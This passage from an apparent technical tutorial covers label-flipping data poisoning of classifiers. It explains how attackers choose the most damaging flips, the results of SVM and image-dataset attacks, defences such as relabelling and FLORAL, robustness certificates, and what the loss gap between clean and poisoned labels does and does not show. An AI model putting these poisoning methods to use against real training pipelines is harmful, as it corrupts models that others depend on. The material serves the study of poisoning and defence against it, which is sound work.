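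At $q=80\%$ and a 20% flip rate, the pulls from the correct and flipped labels cancel. Out of 100 examples, the 80 correct labels pull with a strength of 0.2 each and the 20 flipped ones with 0.8 each, which makes 16 on both sides. The loss reaches its floor at the same point, where the best model that can't memorise gives the true class a probability of $1-\rho$. If a step took the model past that point to 95%, the flipped labels would pull it back with a total strength of 19, against 4 from the correct labels.

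So a small minority of wrong labels can dominate the gradient once the model has learned most of what it can from the correct labels, because the model is then confident in the classes that the wrong labels contradict. If a network has instead memorised a flipped label and gives the true class a probability of only 1%, the ratio is $1/99$ and the flip has almost stopped affecting training.

The ratio holds in deep networks with a binary output, because two copies of the same input share the same log-odds gradient, but it doesn't hold between different inputs. In logistic regression at $q=80\%$, a correctly labelled message with a feature vector four times as long produces as large a gradient as a flipped message. A large gradient that opposes the model's prediction also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In the toy filter, a legitimate message containing "prize" and a spam message containing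 "prize" with a flipped label have the same input and the same supplied label, so their gradients are identical.

### Choosing the most damaging flips

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack relies on the fact that the effects of individual label flips on the gradient add up. If their attacker controls half of the labels in a batch of 64 ($k=50\%$) and has a local budget of $b=20\%$, it may flip 20% of those 32 labels, which is 6.4, rounded down to 6.

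The attacker computes the honest gradient $g$, then looks for the flips that minimize its inner product with the poisoned gradient $\tilde g$. The attacker minimizes this product because a training step of size $s$ along $-\tilde g$ changes the clean loss by approximately $-s\,(g\cdot\tilde g)$. If the product is small and positive, the clean loss falls slowly; if it is zero, the loss barely changes; and if it is negative, the step makes the model worse on the true labels.

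Substituting the gradient shift gives

$$g\cdot\tilde g=\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac1n\sum_{i\in F}(2y_i-1)\,(g\cdot x_i).$$

Each example has a score, $(2y_i-1)(g\cdot x_i)$, that doesn't depend on the attacker's other flips. The attacker flips the controlled labels with the most negative scores until the budget runs out or no negative scores remain. This is optimal because if a set of flips leaves out a controlled label with a lower score than one it includes, swapping the two lowers the total score.

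An example with four messages, two features and all weights at zero is small enough to check by hand. With no labels flipped, the gradient is $(-0.375,\,-0.125)$ and its inner product with itself is 0.156.

| Message | Features | True label | Score | Inner product if only this label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | spam | −0.750 | −0.031 |
| B | (1, 2) | spam | −0.625 | 0.000 |
| C | (−1, 1) | not spam | −0.250 | 0.094 |
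| D | (1, 0) | not spam | +0.375 | 0.250 |

With a budget of one, the rule picks A. The poisoned gradient becomes $(0.125,\,-0.125)$, and a step of size 1 raises the clean loss from 0.693 to 0.729, whereas a step using the correct labels would have lowered it to 0.572. With a budget of two, the rule picks A and B, which gives an inner product of −0.188. The other five pairs all give higher values. D is a legitimate message that looks like spam, so the gradient from its correct label already opposes the gradient from the other three messages. Flipping all four labels would exactly reverse the gradient and give an inner product of −0.156, but flipping all except D gives −0.250.

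Flipping one label at random reduces the progress of the first step from 0.156 with honest labels to an average of 0.078. This matches the factor $1-2\rho$, which is 0.5 at a 25% flip rate. The attacker's best single flip makes the progress negative.

For more than two classes, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's printed rule tries every possible label for each controlled example, finds the one that would lower the inner product most, and ranks the examples by the size of that reduction. In the four-message case, written as softmax regression with two classes, the ranking values are 1.5, 1.25, 0.5 and 0. The first three are the scores above with the sign reversed, and doubled because each class now has its own weights. D gets zero because its true label is already the most damaging one. The rule therefore picks the same flips as the objective.

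The proof works for any fixed reference direction, not just the honest gradient. Using the honest gradient gives the untargeted attack, which hinders learning in general. In the targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to reach particular weights $w^*$ and uses $w^*-w$ as the reference. Minimising the inner product with that direction makes each step move the weights as far towards $w^*$ as the budget allows. The target is a set of weights rather than chosen inputs, so an attacker who wants particular errors would first have to find weights that produce them.

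### How much damage the chosen flips do

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A global budget $\rho=kb$ of 0.1% reduced accuracy by about 6%. With two classes, budgets of up to 25% brought accuracy close to random guessing. With ten classes, a 5% budget reduced accuracy by between 10% and 19%.

By the one-half rule, uniform flips at 25% would leave the best prediction unchanged for every input, so most of the damage in the binary case probably comes from the choice of which labels to flip. Their ten-class tests support this, since random flips with the same $k$ and $b$ generally did less harm.

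More write access often helped the attacker more than a larger flipping budget. In a test on two MNIST digits with $\rho$ held fixed, raising $k$ usually did more damage than raising $b$, because write access gives the attacker more labels to choose from. In the four-message example, an attacker who controls all the messages and may flip a quarter of them always flips A. An attacker who controls a random half and may flip one of the two makes the same number of flips but sometimes has to flip B or C, and the average inner product rises from −0.031 to 0.

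The length of the inputs also affects the ranking. The score is an inner product, so an example with a very long feature vector can rank highly even if it points only roughly in the right direction. In their ten-class experiments, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi followed the common practice of scaling every input to length 1, so the ranking depended on direction alone. They note that without this scaling the advantage over random flips can shrink.

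These results apply to a very capable attacker, who sees the current weights and picks new flips in every epoch (a full pass through the training data). The optimality proof covers only single steps of logistic or softmax regression under plain averaging.

The attack also lowered the accuracy of a two-layer neural network, which the proof does not cover, including when the server replaced averaging with one of two robust aggregators. One takes the median of the submitted values for each weight, and the other averages them after dropping the top and bottom 10%. In these tests the damage approached that of "Little is Enough", an attack in which malicious participants submit gradients directly. They shift every coordinate of the average honest gradient by a few standard deviations, which keeps the result within the normal spread. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's explanation is that gradients from real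 inputs with permissible labels are hard for an aggregator to remove because they also stay close to honest ones.

Peng and colleagues found that robust aggregators worked well against label flips when the data were evenly mixed, but they tested simpler flips, such as swapping each digit $d$ for $9-d$, on a single worker in ten. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi optimised every flip and went up to a budget of 45%. These differences could explain why the two results look at odds.

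### What an attacker gains by changing the inputs

With fixed inputs and fixed weights, a label-only attacker can produce only finitely many gradients in any one step. In a binary problem, an attacker who can flip any 6 or fewer labels in a batch of 64 has about 83 million options. In logistic regression with inputs of length 1, all the resulting gradients lie within $6/64\approx0.094$ of the gradient from the original labels.

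An attacker who can also edit the inputs can exceed that limit. A message labelled "not spam" contributes $px$ to the gradient, and if the model considers it spam, $p$ is at least one half. Making $x$ a thousand times longer then makes the contribution at least five hundred times longer. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* also distinguishes general data poisoning, which can push gradients arbitrarily far from the honest average, from label poisoning in softmax regression, which can't.

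*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes three nested sets of gradients. The largest contains every possible gradient, and an attacker who submits gradients directly can use any of them. The second contains only the gradients that some input and label could produce. The smallest contains only those that a valid input could produce, such as an image with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical network, so there may be no image that produces the gradient the attacker wants.

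At each training step, the attacker computes a malicious gradient from data similar to the training set. It then adjusts a set of images to bring their combined gradient as close as possible to the malicious one, clipping the pixels to the valid range as it does so. It adds these images to the batch, so a contamination level of 1% means 1% extra examples, not that 1% of the labels are flipped.

On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, submitting malicious gradients directly at 1% contamination reduced a small convolutional network to about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. Poisoned images were less reliable at the same contamination level. When Bouaziz and colleagues used images that imitated the Little is Enough gradient, three of four training runs diverged. Images that imitated two other malicious gradients, one pointing against the honest gradient and one at right angles to it, at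 most slowed training slightly.

The poisoned images also did not ruin the network when the learner used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each update, which reduces the effect of unusually large gradients. Without an attack, the network reached its best validation accuracy of 67.1% in epoch 4. At 20% contamination with the Little is Enough images, it still reached 62.1% but took 22 epochs.

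In one of their smaller experiments, they trained a network to tell whether exactly one of two numbers between 0 and 1 was above one half. They then took one wrongly labelled point, repeated it until it made up 10% of the data, and trained the network for one more step. For the worst choice of point, accuracy fell close to that of random guessing. This attack falls between label flipping and full control of the inputs. Only the point's label was false, but the attacker also chose where to put the point and how often to repeat it, which a label-only attacker cannot do.

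On CIFAR-10, the attack was strongest when the "images" could contain any numbers, weaker when they had to be valid images, and weakest when each had to stay very close to a real one. In the 2025 journal version, Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now because the attacker needs the current weights and a chance to intervene at every step. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker needs both too.

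## How many flipped labels can a classifier withstand?

An attacker who corrupts a dataset usually gets only one chance, before training starts. Against that attacker, the toy spam filter has an exact breaking point. The filter is right 90% of the time as long as its weight is positive. The weight is positive as long as "prize" agrees with the supplied label on more than half of the 200 messages, and with the true labels it agrees on 180. An attacker who flips 81 of those 180 labels leaves only 99 agreements, so the weight turns negative and accuracy drops to 10%. But a flip can remove at most one agreement, so no choice of 79 flips can lower the accuracy at all. The filter withstands every attack on up to 39.5% of its labels, and a well-chosen attack on 40.5% ruins it. (With exactly 80 flips the weight can reach zero, which leaves the filter at fifty-fifty on every message.)

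That answer combines a working attack with a certificate, which is a proof that covers every possible choice of flips. The attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage the attack does, and the certificate shows that the worst case is no worse than a stated limit. The two bounds are equal for the toy filter, but they are usually far apart for realistic classifiers, whose true tolerance is somewhere in between.

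### Attacks that choose their flips before training

Write $u_i=1$ if the attacker flips the label of training example $i$, and $u_i=0$ otherwise. The two-level problem that Paudice and colleagues pose is then

$$\max_{u}\; L_{\text{val}}\bigl(w(u)\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad w(u)=\arg\min_{w}L_{\text{poisoned}}(w;u)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i u_i=p .$$

$L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a clean, held-out validation set, and $p$ is the maximum number of labels the attacker can flip. The $w(u)$ term makes the problem difficult because each candidate set of flips requires its own training run, and the effect of one flip depends on the others.

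The greedy search adds one flip at a time and chooses each by its effect on the held-out clean loss, not on accuracy. On the toy filter, no single flip causes an error, so a search guided by accuracy would have no way to choose its first flip, whereas the loss rises with the first flip. The best first flip may not belong to the best set of 20, so the several-fold rise in error that the search achieved is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. The setting favoured the attacker, because the digit classifier had 784 input pixels and only 100 training examples.

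In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had already found a way to avoid most of the retraining. A support vector machine (SVM) minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. Its boundary between the classes is flat with a linear kernel, but can bend around small groups of examples with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares examples by their distance.

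Their attack searches for a relabelled dataset that the original SVM fits badly but an SVM trained on the new labels fits well. The first condition favours flipping examples far from the boundary. The second rules out flips that the retrained SVM would treat as outliers. The algorithm alternates between training the SVM with the flips fixed and choosing the flips with the SVM fixed, and usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds. This takes about three seconds on 300 examples. The authors also tried an exhaustive search over the more than $7\times10^{30}$ ways to flip 20 of 300 labels, but stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation.

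They first tested the attack on two artificial patterns, flipping 20 of the 100 training labels. The table gives the error on 800 test examples.

| Pattern and classifier | No flips | Random flips | Flips furthest from the boundary | Optimised flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
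| Parabolic pattern, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

On ten real datasets, Xiao and colleagues measured how many labels an attacker has to flip to raise the error to 50%. They count 50% as the worst result on balanced data, because anyone who knows that a classifier is wrong more often than that can reverse its answers and be right more than half the time. With 200 training examples and a linear kernel, the attacker had to flip 37% to 47% of the labels at random, depending on the dataset, or 17% to 44% with the optimised attack. With an RBF kernel, the ranges were 7% to 42% for random flips and 2% to 22% for optimised ones.

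The 2% figure is less alarming because it comes from a dataset on which the RBF classifier was already wrong more than a third of the time with hardly any labels flipped, so the attack had less error to add. On the satellite-image data, where the error started below 10%, the optimised attack needed to flip 22% of the labels. The training sets were also very small. For the dataset with the lowest figure, the share of flipped labels needed rose from 1.4% to 3.9% as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples.

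Xiao and colleagues' optimised attack did not always need the fewest flips, although they conclude that it did. With a linear kernel and 200 examples, simply flipping the labels furthest from the boundary needed fewer flips on four of their ten datasets. An optimised attack is limited by the approximation it uses, so its failure doesn't prove that a classifier is safe.

### Random flips on two image datasets

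Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how random label flips affect accuracy on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in the same format. They replaced each flipped label with a randomly chosen wrong one. They trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000. One was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which vote on the class of each image. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

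| Dataset | Flip rate | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 90.05% | 84.00% | 94.75% |
| | 5% | 87.65% | 81.25% | 94.20% |
| | 10% | 85.90% | 80.45% | 94.40% |
| | 20% | 83.00% | 79.05% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 82.95% | 76.65% | 84.55% |
| | 5% | 81.05% | 71.50% | 83.85% |
| | 10% | 79.75% | 70.05% | 83.95% |
| | 20% | 77.95% | 70.65% | 84.35% |

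With 5% of MNIST labels flipped, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for logistic regression, 2.75 for the linear SVM and 0.55 for the random forest. The forest's drops in accuracy are too small to rank, because Khan and Abusaqer ran each condition with one random seed and tested on only 2,000 images. A test set of that size gives a standard error of about half a point at 95% accuracy and one point at 70%. This noise probably explains why the forest did better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%.

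Uniform flips at 20% don't change the best prediction for a single image, according to the one-half rule and its extension to ten classes. The linear models still lost accuracy, probably because they had too little data. Logistic regression on 784 pixels and ten classes has 7,850 parameters, almost one for each training image, so individual wrong labels can change its predictions considerably. A decision tree can fit wrong labels too, but each one affects only the small region of images grouped with it. Each tree in a forest typically trains on a different random sample of the data, so most of the other trees will outvote its mistakes.

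None of this shows that a random forest withstands label-flipping attacks in general, because nobody in this experiment was choosing the flips.

### Why chosen flips do more damage

Random flips mostly cancel out. On average, they shorten the first gradient without changing its direction, and the random variation around that average shrinks as the dataset grows. For the toy filter with 10% random flips, the standard deviation of the gradient shift falls from 0.02 to 0.002 if the training set grows from 200 messages to 20,000. Chosen flips all shift the gradient in the same direction, so more data at the same flip rate doesn't average them out. Xiao and colleagues' figures for one vehicle-sensor dataset fit this pattern. When they increased the training set from 100 to 300 examples, the share of labels they had to flip at random to break a linear SVM rose from 38.5% to 42.5%. With optimised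 flips, the share stayed almost constant, going from 17.1% to 17.4%.

Concentrating the flips on one recognisable group of inputs is one way to use the choice, but it can only ruin that group. In a linear model the attacker can do much more, because all inputs share the same weights. Suppose a one-weight filter without an intercept trains on ten messages. Nine of them have a feature value of $+1$ if they are spam and $-1$ if they are legitimate. The tenth is a spam message with a value of $+10$. At zero weight, each of the nine correct labels contributes $-0.5$ to the summed gradient. If the attacker flips the tenth label, it contributes $+5$, and the sum is

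$$9\times(-0.5)+5=+0.5 .$$

Training therefore lowers the weight to about $-0.018$, and the filter misclassifies all ten messages. Flipping any other label would have left the weight positive and every message correctly classified. One random flip thus has a 10% chance of making the filter misclassify every message and a 90% chance of causing no errors, while an attacker who can see the features can choose the harmful flip every time.

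Choosing which labels to flip helps the attacker much less against the toy filter with the word "prize". All its inputs have the same length and there is only one weight to move, so choosing well lowers the breaking point only from about 50% to about 40%. The gain from choosing therefore depends on the data and the model as well as the flip rate. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, an SVM variant designed to tolerate random label noise did so, but the optimised attack still damaged it badly.

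### Relabelling, and training against flips

If damaging flips tend to be far from the boundary, their labels should also differ from those of their neighbours. Paudice and colleagues use this in a defence that relabels the training set. Each example takes the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours if that label's share is at least $\eta$. They set $\eta$ to one half and used the trusted set to pick $k$. At a 20% flip rate, the defence brought the error back to about its clean level on the breast-cancer and spam data, and close to it on the digits. Without an attack, it made the classifier slightly worse because it also relabels some correctly labelled examples.

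FLORAL, the defence proposed in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, leaves the dataset alone and flips labels during training instead. It uses the fact that an SVM gives every training example a multiplier $\lambda_i$ between 0 and a fixed cap $C$, and classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,k(x,x_i)+b,$$

where the labels $y_i$ are $\pm1$, $k$ is the kernel and $b$ is a constant. Examples with a multiplier of zero have no influence on the prediction. Those with large multipliers largely determine the boundary.

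In each round of FLORAL, a simulated attacker ranks the training examples by their current multipliers and flips the labels of a random $k$ of the top $2k$, where $k$ is now the number of flips per round. The learner then moves the multipliers one gradient step towards the best fit for those labels and adjusts them to satisfy the SVM's constraints again. The flips differ from round to round, so the final boundary can't depend too heavily on any one label. If the supplied data already contain flips, the simulated attacker will sometimes flip a wrong label back. On an artificial dataset of two interleaved crescents, it restored 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels.

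The designers considered training against the flips with the highest loss, the more obvious worst case, but rejected this because they argue that an SVM already resists such outliers, which are the flips furthest from the boundary. This reasoning is open to doubt, since in Xiao and colleagues' experiments on linear SVMs, flipping exactly those labels worked about as well as the optimised attack.

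The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test data at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The neural network is a small one for the crescents and digits, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, for the IMDB film reviews.

| Data | Flip rate | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| | 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 85.5% |
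| | 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| | 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 64.7% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 10% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| | 25% | 83.0% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Film reviews | 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| | 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| | 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

The gains over an ordinary SVM are large on the crescents and the digits. On the film reviews, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9.2 points at a 40% flip rate, but 8.7 of those points come from replacing the network's last layer with an ordinary SVM. Training against flips adds about half a point. The SVMs there also worked on features from a RoBERTa model that seems to have learned from clean labels, which would give them an advantage that a defender with only poisoned data wouldn't have. And the attack on the digits was the same top-multiplier attack that FLORAL simulates during training, so that test says little about unfamiliar attacks.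 (The authors did try it against Paudice and colleagues' attack and two others, and report higher accuracy there as well.)

The relabelling defence had mixed results in the same experiments. It helped on the digits, where it reached 97.7% at a 10% flip rate. But on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, it reached only 70.6%, far below the SVM with no defence, and on the unpoisoned crescents it lowered accuracy by almost nine points. Although these tests used different settings from the original ones, including 1,000 neighbours for the reviews, they show that relabelling can do more harm than the attack.

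FLORAL's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The kernel compares every pair of training examples, which makes 400 million comparisons for the 20,000 reviews, and training takes hundreds of rounds. The multipliers are proven to converge under certain conditions, but the resulting classifier is not proven to be accurate. FLORAL therefore makes it harder for tested attacks to succeed, but doesn't limit the damage an untested one could do.

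### Proving that no set of flips can change a prediction

The simplest certificates rely on a vote. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that split the training data into hundreds or thousands of separate parts, train one model on each and combine their predictions. If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for "spam", an attacker has to change at least 200 votes to force a tie. Each training example belongs to only one part, so this takes at least 200 flips. The proof is short, but it covers the combined vote of models that were each trained on a thousandth of the data, and that vote may be much less accurate than one model trained on all of it.

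*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single network instead. Most of its experiments use graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using both the links and each node's features. Usually only a few nodes have labels.

Their method starts from a known result about networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network, trained by gradient descent with the hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer's weights, makes the same predictions as an SVM that uses the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's entry $Q_{ij}$ measures how strongly a small training step on example $j$ changes the network's output for example $i$. Finding how a flipped label affects the whole training run then reduces to finding how it affects an SVM, which is much easier.

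Let $\hat s$ be the sign of the network's output for a test node $t$ after training on the original labels. The attacker wants new labels $\tilde y$, with at most the permitted number of flips, that reverse this sign. The strongest possible attack solves

$$\min_{\tilde y,\;\alpha}\;\hat s\sum_i\tilde y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}\quad\text{where } \alpha \text{ is optimal for an SVM trained on } \tilde y ,$$

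and the $\alpha_i$ are the SVM's multipliers. If this minimum is above zero, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction. If it is below zero, the solution includes a set of flips that does. The certificate is therefore exact, because the same calculation gives either a proof of safety or a successful attack.

This is another two-level problem, but training an SVM is a convex problem, so a fixed list of equations and inequalities holds at its optimum and nowhere else. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training run with that list, which leaves a single minimisation. It still contains products such as $z_i=\tilde y_i\alpha_i$, which would normally make it very hard to solve exactly. But $\tilde y_i$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$, and $\alpha_i$ has to be between 0 and $C$, so four linear inequalities can replace the product without any approximation:

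$$0\le\alpha_i-z_i\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad 0\le\alpha_i+z_i\le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

They force $z_i=\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i=+1$ and $z_i=-\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i=-1$. Similar replacements elsewhere turn the whole problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that commercial software can solve when it is small enough.

A certificate for one test node assumes that the attacker chooses the flips to target that node. But a real attacker can poison the training set only once, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also compute a collective certificate, based on the single set of flips that changes the most predictions. The next table gives collective results for a two-class version of the citation graph Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes and 50 test nodes. Each figure is the average share of predictions that the worst possible attack leaves unchanged.

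| Flipped labels out of 20 | Graph convolutional network | Network that ignores the links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | 86.4% | 66.0% |
| 2 (10%) | 55.6% | 44.0% |
| 3 (15%) | 46.8% | 40.0% |
| 4 (20%) | 43.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 (30%) | 41.6% | 34.4% |
| 10 (50%) | 8.4% | 17.2% |

A prediction survives if the attack doesn't change it, whether or not it was correct. The links between papers protect the graph network against small attacks, presumably because each prediction uses several neighbouring papers. This advantage becomes a disadvantage when the attacker can flip half of the labels.

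The curve is almost flat between three and six flips, and the authors say the cause is still unclear. One possible explanation is that three or four flips are enough to push nearly every prediction into the same class. That would change about half of the predictions in a fairly balanced two-class problem, and the attacker would need many more flips to reverse the rest.

An attacker who targets only one prediction is far stronger. On the same graph, four flips chosen separately for each node can change any prediction of any network tested. On Citeseer, a citation graph with six classes and 120 labelled nodes, a graph convolutional network has a clean accuracy of 66%. Only 10.7% of its predictions are both correct and safe from a single tailored flip, and no correct prediction is safe from two.

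These limits are broadly in line with what attacks achieve. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite an attack by Lingam and colleagues in which one flip lowered a graph network's accuracy by over 17% on a smaller version of Cora. In Sabanayagam and colleagues' certificate for two-class Cora-ML, the worst single flip changes 13.6% of the graph convolutional network's predictions. The datasets differ, so the larger figure doesn't contradict the certificate. Both results suggest that when labels are this scarce, even a 5% flip rate is dangerous.

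These percentages can't be applied to MNIST, where a 5% flip rate means hundreds of flips among thousands of labels. This method cannot feasibly compute an exact certificate for a problem of that size. With two classes, the program needs three yes-or-no variables for each labelled example, so 20 labels need 60 variables and 8,000 would need 24,000, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even with 20 labels and 50 test nodes, the collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. The guarantee is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network, it holds with a probability that approaches one as the width grows, but nobody has worked out the constants needed to calculate a sufficient width.

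### Bounds for ordinary training

Sosnin and colleagues give up exactness to certify finite-width networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Many earlier guarantees, including the one by Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), covered only linear models. The new method keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value an attacker could have produced so far. At each step, it calculates the smallest and largest gradients that any permitted poisoning could produce with any weights inside the intervals, then widens the intervals to match. If every set of weights inside the final intervals classifies an input the same way, no permitted attack can change that prediction. The bound allows for new flips in every batch, so it also covers attackers like El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's.

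In the toy filter, this method gives limits on the weight that hold for every allowed attack, but they are looser than necessary. The filter's gradient is $p-a$, where $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ and $a$ is the share of messages on which "prize" agrees with the supplied label. With up to 20 flips among 200 labels, $a$ can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, the weight after one step must be between 0.3 and 0.5. For the second step's lower limit, the method subtracts the largest possible gradient, $0.622-0.8=-0.178$, from the lowest weight, 0.3, which gives 0.478. But that gradient requires a weight of 0.5, and the filter can't have both weights at once. The lowest weight that any attack could produce after two steps is 0.526.

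The error is harmless after two steps because the lower limit is still positive, which proves that the attack changes no predictions. But the error grows, and by the tenth step the lower limit has fallen to $-0.15$ and the certificate fails, even though the real filter's weight would be at least 1.21 whichever 20 labels the attacker flipped. In a network with many weights, the limits are also loose because the method picks the worst examples to poison separately for each weight, whereas a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. A failed certificate therefore does not show whether any attack would work.

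## When does a gap between clean and poisoned loss show that an attack worked?

Certificates and test attacks describe what label flips could do to a classifier, but someone with a trained model wants to know what the flips actually did. They can start by checking the model's losses. A large gap between the clean loss and the poisoned loss does not by itself show that the attack worked, because an unharmed model can have one too.

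Suppose an attacker flips 20% of the labels, spread evenly, in a separable two-class problem. A model that resists the flips assigns 80% probability to the true class on every example, which is the best it can do without memorising. A model that memorises assigns 99% to every supplied label, right or wrong. A model the attacker has steered assigns 80% to the wrong class on every example.

| Model | Clean loss | Poisoned loss | Loss gap | Training accuracy, supplied labels | Training accuracy, true labels |
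|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 0.223 | 0.500 | +0.277 | 80% | 100% |
| Memorising | 0.929 | 0.010 | −0.919 | 100% | 80% |
| Steered | 1.609 | 1.332 | −0.277 | 20% | 0% |

The loss gap equals the flip rate times the mean margin of the flipped examples, so it depends only on the model's behaviour on those examples. If the model resists the attack, the gap is positive because the model still fits their true labels better than the flipped ones. A negative gap shows that the model learned the flips, meaning it fits the flipped labels better.

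A network can learn the flipped labels and still classify new inputs correctly. For example, two memorising networks could both match the table. One could fit each wrong label as an isolated exception and give the true class 99% probability on every new input. The other could copy the label of the nearest training example and so get a fifth of new inputs wrong. Both would have a loss gap of −0.919, but their held-out clean losses would be 0.010 and 0.929.

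The size of the gap doesn't reliably show whether an attack worked either. Flipping the label of the one message with a feature value of 10 made the one-weight filter misclassify all ten of its training messages, but its clean loss is 0.711 and its poisoned loss is 0.693, a gap of only −0.018. A memorising network has a gap about fifty times as large in magnitude, yet may have lost no accuracy.

A positive gap doesn't prove that a model is safe either. The resisting model is still useless to the mail provider with a 90% threshold. An attack on a small group of inputs can also succeed while the average margin across all flipped examples stays positive.

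Harm can be measured only by testing the model on correctly labelled data that it didn't train on, and those data must include the inputs the attacker cares about. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* describes a backdoor that requires flipping 3% of CIFAR-10 labels. The backdoor works on 99.7% of images containing the trigger but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by only about three points.

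### Why the steered model can't be a finished fit

With all its weights at zero, logistic regression assigns every example a probability of 50%, and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ whatever the labels are. If training on a fixed set of labels converges, it reaches the lowest possible poisoned loss, which can't be above 0.693. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this limit, because the penalty is zero when the weights are zero. If the supplied labels are unbalanced, an intercept lowers the limit, for example to 0.611 when 30% of them are "spam". The steered model's poisoned loss of 1.332 is almost twice the limit for balanced labels.

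The ten-message filter misclassifies every message, yet its poisoned loss is 0.6927, just under the ceiling. The flipped message has a long feature vector, so its loss is noticeably lower, which offsets the slightly higher loss on the other nine. A model that is equally confident on every example can't offset its errors this way. At a 20% flip rate, if it gives the wrong class a probability of even 51% on every example, its poisoned loss is 0.705, which is above the ceiling.

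So the steered model can arise only if the fit hasn't converged or the flips change during training. A single oversized step can leave the fit unconverged. In the ten-message filter, a first step of size 28 moves the weight from 0 to −1.4. At that weight, the model assigns about 80% probability to the wrong class for each of the nine ordinary messages, and the poisoned loss is about 1.46.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker does the latter by choosing new flips at every step, so the current weights needn't be a good fit to the current labels. But even this attacker can't hold logistic regression in the steered state for long. Write $L(w)$ for the poisoned loss on the current labels. Because $L$ is convex,

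$$w\cdot\nabla L(w)\;\ge\;L(w)-\ln 2 .$$

Whenever the poisoned loss is above $\ln 2$, the right-hand side is positive, so a small gradient descent step shortens the weight vector and moves the model's predictions back towards 50% for each class. One might therefore observe the steered model partway through training.

A deep network with a binary output can also reach a loss of $\ln 2$ by setting its last layer to zero, which gives each class a probability of 1/2. If its training loss ends above $\ln 2$, the network fits its own training labels worse than those constant predictions would, so the training loss alone is enough to show that something is wrong.

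### What a low poisoned loss guarantees

A low poisoned loss does guarantee something about the examples whose labels the attacker left alone. Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so dropping the flipped examples from the sum can only make it smaller:

$$\text{poisoned loss}\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i\notin F}\ell_i .$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $F$ is the set of flipped examples. There are $(1-\rho)n$ unflipped examples, so dividing by their share gives

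$$\text{average loss on unflipped examples}\;\le\;\frac{\text{poisoned loss}}{1-\rho}.$$

At a 20% flip rate and a poisoned loss of 0.010, the unflipped examples have an average loss of at most 0.013. A binary classifier has a loss of at least $\ln 2$ on any example it misclassifies, so it misclassifies at most 1.8% of the unflipped examples. The defender doesn't need to know the exact flip rate $\rho$, since any upper limit on it gives a valid, slightly weaker bound.

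The bound is informative only for models that have fitted the flips. For the resisting model, it allows an average loss of up to 0.626 and an error rate of up to 90% on the unflipped examples, but the actual values are 0.223 and zero. To guarantee an error rate below 10% on those examples, the poisoned loss would have to be below about 0.055. A model that can't memorise can't get below 0.500 here, so the bound can't guarantee that error rate, however accurate the model is.

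### From training loss to test loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, use a related argument to reach the test loss, their term for the expected held-out clean loss. Their attacker doesn't flip labels in the existing data but adds $\epsilon n$ malicious examples to $n$ clean ones. For a model with weights $\theta$, with $\mathcal D_c$ the clean examples and $\mathcal D_p$ the added ones, the chain is

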